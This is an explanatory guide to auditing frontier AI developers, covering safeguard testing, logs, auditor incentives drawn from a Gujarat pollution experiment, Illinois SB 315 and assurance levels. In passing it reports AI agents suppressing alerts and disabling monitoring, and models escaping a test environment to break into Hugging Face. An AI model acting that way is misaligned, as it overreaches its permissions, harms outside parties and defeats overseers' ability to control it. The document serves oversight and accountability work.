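The figure applies only to the kind of request the auditor sent and the period when they sent it. A test of three thousand English requests about malware doesn't show how well the filter handles requests about biology or requests in Thai, or how well the version installed the following month works. It also doesn't measure how well the safeguard withstands a determined attacker, who will look for its weakest point instead of sending random requests.

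The number of accounts matters as much as the number of requests. Suppose the safeguard is missing for 2% of customers. If the auditor sends 100 requests from each of 30 randomly chosen account types, there is a 55% chance that none of them belongs to the unprotected group. The auditor would see no failures and might report a failure rate below 0.1%, even though 2% of customers had no protection. Sending 20 requests from each of 149 randomly chosen account types would keep the total near 3,000 and give a 95% chance of including at least one unprotected type.

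### Comparing products and regions

When an auditor can predict where safeguards may be missing, testing those places directly is more efficient than random sampling. A provider may offer the same model through a website, a programming interface, a phone app and another company's cloud, with free and paid versions in dozens of countries. The auditor can send the same requests through each of these within a short time and compare the results.

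Suppose six of 300 dangerous requests get through on the website and 21 of 300 get through on the programming interface. If both had equal protection, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in 1,000. The auditor should then ask which safeguards run on each product. There may be an innocent explanation, for example that the auditor's business account belonged to a programme for verified security researchers. But if the framework requires the same protection everywhere, the gap is a breach whatever the reason.

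This comparison can't cover a company's internal use of its models, because outside accounts can't test it. According to OpenAI's card, its internal monitoring covered all employees' use of Codex through standard software set-ups. An auditor would need to ask the company how much work ran through non-standard set-ups.

### Logs, staff and incident records

Configuration logs show which filter ran on which service, at what limit, and who changed it. The auditor should take these logs directly from the servers, since a screenshot shows a setting only at one moment, and check that the logged filter and limit match the version the provider assessed. Test requests help the auditor check the logs. If dangerous requests get through while the log shows the filter running normally, either the filter is weak or the log is wrong.

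The logs need protection from the AI systems they record as well as from staff. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the California lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An auditor should therefore ask for copies of the logs kept on a system the agents can't reach, and look for periods with unusually few alerts.

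Interviews can reveal safeguards that exist mainly on paper. The auditor can ask the engineers on duty what happened after the last serious alert, then compare their account with the records. The auditor can also ask reviewers how often they have stopped something and what happened when they did. Interviews work best when the auditor meets junior staff without their managers and asks several people the same question. Interviews don't measure how often a safeguard fails, but they are often the quickest way to learn which logs to request.

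Auditors can use incident records to estimate roughly what share of safeguard failures a provider's monitoring detects. If customers and outside researchers reported 20 confirmed failures last year, and the monitoring had already flagged 12 of them, that suggests a detection rate of about 60%. The estimate may be too low or too high, because outsiders notice some kinds of failure more easily than others. If a provider has no incidents on record, its safeguards may be excellent, or nobody may be looking for failures.

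### Guidance on evaluating safeguards

In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are enough. Reassessment matters most for safeguards in use, because evidence gathered before release covers a filter and a set of attacks that will soon be out of date.

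In May 2025 the institute added a worked example in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. In it, a hypothetical developer pays skilled testers to attack the safeguards and measures how much effort they need. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would discourage, and repeats the exercise while the model is in use. This covers what random requests leave out, but the estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how many attackers there are and how persistent they would be.

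The institute's results show why both kinds of evidence are necessary. Its first trends report, in December 2025, said that safeguards appeared to be improving, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that two months later the institute announced an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems. A safeguard can stop more ordinary misuse each year and still fail against experts. OpenAI's card also reports that outside testers, in 2,151 hours of work, found 132 confirmed cases that the filter should have blocked but didn't. These cases are useful for repairing the filter, but because the testers were searching for failures, the count doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary traffic.

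In October 2026 the institute also described the technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need. An auditor can ask a developer which parts of this guidance it followed and why it left out the others, though none of it is law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the Midas Project's argument that the model's High cybersecurity rating triggered the safeguards and that SB 53 made the framework binding.

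OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability came with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the requirement applied, and less about the facts. In its own card, OpenAI states that its internal monitoring reviewed activity only after it happened, and so would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. It also admits that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. OpenAI therefore relied on the model lacking an ability that the company could not measure well. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the original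 wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

That last criticism is persuasive even if OpenAI was right about the model. A developer that interprets a condition only after a model may have met it can choose the less demanding interpretation. An auditor can prevent this by requiring the dated plan described earlier to state what triggers each safeguard and which test determines whether the trigger has been met.

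The California Attorney General's Office, which enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time. No ruling or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the Midas Project's founder argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy. But they were newer models, so the attack doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

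In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three more times. OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law, and promised in it to place each new model in a risk tier for four kinds of danger, including loss of control. According to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), the safety reports for its next three major releases contained no such tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and said its older framework remained the foundation of its approach. Anyone can check the allegation against the published reports, but only an auditor with access to internal records could tell whether OpenAI had assigned tiers without publishing them.

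California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, under laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments, and that it told the public those experiments were under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

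OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. The allegations remain unproven. Removing safeguards is often legitimate in a capability test. When they are removed, the isolated test environment is the main protection for everyone outside it, so the auditor has to test that environment and the monitoring around it as carefully as any public filter.

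## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

An audit can itself be the substituted input. A report can satisfy a rule requiring an independent audit on paper even when the auditor tested very little or wrote what the client wanted. The Supermicro-linked indictment alleges that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and the disputed claims about Delve are that audit firms approved reports without proper checks. The best evidence on how common false audits can become and what reduces them comes from a field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

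### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water emissions. On paper, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

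*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

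1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

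The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of them. Auditors had reported 7% of these factories as over the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the repeat readings put 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of the factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

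The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories in the new one. This suggests that better incentives, not just better auditors, explain the improvement.

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came from the dirtiest factories and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. The size of the average reduction is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the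 top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

### How far the result carries over to AI

AI developers that choose and pay their own auditors have the same conflict of interest as the factories. They would also like to stay just below certain limits, such as a capability score that triggers stronger safeguards. The audited company hired its own auditor in every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, so regulators have few working alternatives to copy.

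The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, for example, an auditor could pocket the higher fee.

Random assignment is harder when there are few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI, most of them at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. Conflicts of interest with a given developer would rule out some of them. A new auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where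 this takes a long time, and a three-year assignment would still prevent the developer from dismissing an auditor over an unwelcome finding.

Repeat checks for AI audits would need a different design from those in Gujarat. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings and each had an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the colleges had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one. An AI auditor might do only a few audits a year. If a supervisor repeated one audit in five, a single dishonest audit would have an 80% chance of not being repeated. Repeating part of every audit would be better. If 10 of an audit's 50 test results are false, re-running 10 tests at random gives a 92% chance of including at least one of the false results.

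An auditor's accuracy bonus should depend only on results that someone can reproduce. A supervisor can re-run an evaluation or recount chip-hours, just as anyone with the right equipment can measure particulates again. But honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and a bonus for that judgement would reward auditors for guessing what the supervisor thinks.

### What the laws require

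Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the Illinois law requires annual audits from 2028, adding independent verification to the kind of disclosure rules that California and New York have. The engrossed bill sets out the details, but it predates the signed act, so an auditor should confirm them in the final text.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The lead auditor signs the report, which must describe the methods, the information reviewed, any material deviations from the law and any conflicts of interest among the staff. Within 30 days of receiving the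 report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

These rules leave most of the Gujarat reforms out:

| Feature | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | The developer chooses |
| Payment | Flat fee from a central pool | The developer pays, but not according to the results |
| Repeat checks | 20% of readings | None required |
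| Reward for accuracy | Bonus in the second year | None |

An Illinois auditor who reports a serious failure will still receive this year's fee, but the developer may not hire them next year. The state could reduce that pressure by paying auditors itself. It already plans to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, and a similar charge could fund a central pool for auditors' fees.

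Since developers write their own frameworks, even an honest auditor may confirm only that a developer followed a weak plan. The engrossed text entitles the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General only to a redacted copy of the report, although another clause anticipates that they may obtain an unredacted one. A regulator that sees only the redacted copy can't easily judge whether the audit was thorough.

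As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing audits required by state law, and would have given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, another California bill, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and would have given developers some protection from lawsuits in return for certification. That protection could attract developers to the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to supervise the certifiers closely. Legislators have had until September 2026 to amend both bills, so anyone relying on them should check their current text and status.

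The EU gives more of the work to a public body. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine. Because the provider doesn't choose these evaluators, the arrangement is closer to the one tested in Gujarat. But the Act doesn't require evaluations at regular intervals, so a provider may never face one.

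Voluntary commitments can look similar on paper. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not legally enforceable. Anthropic also committed that month to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators might notice more than an auditor who visits once a year, but the company has leverage over them if it can end the arrangement. When a developer cites either commitment as evidence of compliance, the auditor should ask for the contract and check who can terminate it, who decides what the evaluators see, and whether they may publish without permission.

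### Four levels of assurance

Readers can't tell from the word "audit" how thoroughly the auditor investigated. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how much access the auditor had and what they had to take on trust.

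| Level | Typical access and length | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions, with filters on and off; written statements from the company; usually a few weeks | Obvious dangerous capabilities and basic failures of safeguards | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, compute records, staff interviews; several months | Negligence, selected test results, gaps between policy and practice | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
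| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring over several years | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring systems or hardware, collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

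Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deliberate deception. At the first two levels, the auditor assumes the company isn't actively trying to deceive. A clean AAL-1 report is therefore almost no evidence against a staged warehouse or a hidden training run, even if the auditor is highly competent. AAL-2 is the lowest level that addresses several of the substitutions described earlier, because the auditor repeats some of the company's evaluations and checks that the audited model matches the deployed one.

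In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investment began soon. That looks optimistic for AAL-4, since researchers have tested many of the methods for verifying computation only on single chips or in simulations. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 for the most advanced. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from an audit requirement, but the paper makes only modest claims for audits at the lower levels.

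An accurate audit can still mislead if it covers only some of a developer's models. A developer may have a well-protected public model and an internal version with wider permissions and fewer filters. An auditor who examines only the public model can truthfully report that it is well controlled, but readers may take the finding to describe the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". Auditors can prevent it by starting from a full list of the developer's models, comparing that list with the compute records, and stating in the report which models they left out.

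The findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the model version, safeguards and products it depends on, and lapse automatically if these change materially. Illinois's annual report has no such mechanism, so a developer could pass in January, replace a filter in February, and still display the January report until the next one appears.

### Secrecy and cost

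The audit requirement in SB 315 was contentious among some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. Developers have good reason to worry that an auditor with deep access could leak model weights or training methods, or that one who works for several rivals could carry ideas between them, even unintentionally. Export controls may also restrict what foreign members of the audit team can see.

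Merging companies manage this with a "clean team", which reads the other side's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information would give an unfair advantage. AI auditors can work on the developer's premises and devices under contracts that penalise leaks. Secure hardware could let them test a model without seeing the weights. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

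Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to review material on site. These restrictions protect secrets but could leave too little evidence for anyone to check the auditor's work. A good compromise would be for auditors to keep full working papers in a sealed archive at the developer's site, with a hash of the archive filed with the regulator. A second auditor could then inspect the papers without removing them.

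Redactions need a similar check. METR has reviewed a developer's unredacted safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. An Illinois auditor could do the same, since the engrossed bill gives auditors access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law.

The cost objection is weaker for the companies that Illinois covers. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. Staff time and delayed releases may cost more than the auditor's fee. If audits are voluntary, careful developers bear costs that their careless competitors avoid, which is an argument for requiring audits of everyone. Suddenly requiring AAL-3 would be harder to defend, because there are too few qualified auditors.

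### Who checks the auditor

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. Congress created it after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to set standards, examine audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be well suited to running the repeat checks used in Gujarat, because it would have no reason to please the developer.

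Some of the usual independence rules will be hard to apply. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as at risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only five frontier developers, for equal fees, would get 20% of its fees from each. It could take other clients, or regulators could raise the limit, but that would make payment from a central pool more important. At AAL-3 and above, Brundage and colleagues would require payment to come from an outside source.

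Until a supervisory body exists, anyone who relies on an audit report has to examine the auditor as well as the findings. Useful things to ask for are:

- the contract, including who can end it and who approves publication
- the auditor's income from the developer over the past three years, including any consulting
- shares in the developer held by the audit team, and recent jobs there
- a list of everything the auditor asked for and did not receive
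- drafts of the report, with the developer's comments and the resulting changes

Developers should be able to correct factual errors in a draft audit report, but it is suspicious if a finding disappears without new evidence. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor should report the matter as unverified and explain what the missing evidence might have shown.

### When substitution doesn't pay

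Better auditors change a developer's behaviour only if their findings have consequences. For a developer that considers only money, substitution doesn't pay when:

probability of a penalty × penalty > saving

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is €300 million. If a substitution saves €30 million, it breaks even when the probability of that fine is 30 ÷ 300, or 10%.

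That calculation assumes the maximum fine. A fine of €60 million would raise the break-even probability to 50%, and at €30 million even certain punishment would only cancel the gain. A penalty also requires the auditor to find the substitution and report it, and the regulator to act. If the chances of these three steps are 50%, 50% and 40%, the chance of a penalty is 10%. An auditor who always reported what it found would double that to 20% with no better technical tests.

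The American state fines are far smaller. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can bring a case, as Latham & Watkins note. A first fine can't outweigh a $30 million saving even if detection is certain. One substitution might break several rules, for example if it involves a false statement and a breach of the developer's own framework. But it would take 11 violations, each with the maximum fine, for the total to exceed the saving.

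The cap also weakens the audit requirement. A developer that skips the audit will almost certainly be caught, because it will have no report to publish. But the first fine is at most $1 million, about the lowest estimated price of an AAL-2 audit. A developer that considered only direct costs would have little reason to buy a thorough audit in the first year instead of paying the fine. It would have even less reason to choose one over a cheaper AAL-1 audit, since the law doesn't specify a level.

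Damage to reputation can make up some of the difference. With a 10% chance of detection and a saving of $30 million, the total loss on discovery has to exceed $300 million to deter the company. If the fine is $1 million, the other $299 million would have to come from lost customers, delayed releases or a lower valuation. That is about 3% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, which is plausible if a few large customers leave. But customers can react only to findings they can see and understand, so heavy redaction of an audit report weakens this deterrent too.

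### Protecting people who report from inside

Employees can raise the chance of detection more cheaply than many technical tests. Suppose an audit has a 5% chance of exposing a substitution, and ten employees know about it, each with an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance of exposure is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 22%. In the EU example above, that would be enough to make the substitution unprofitable if exposure always led to the maximum fine. But employees don't decide independently. If they all fear the same manager, the chance could be close to 5%.

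The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the reports about it.

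The protection has two gaps that matter for substitution. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who notices an undeclared cloud bill, or a technician who sees chips leave the building, may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The list of people to whom a covered employee may safely report includes the Attorney General, the state agency, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but it doesn't mention the outside auditor. Before interviewing staff, an auditor should therefore get the developer to promise in writing not to retaliate against anyone who answers questions, and give each employee the number of the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline.
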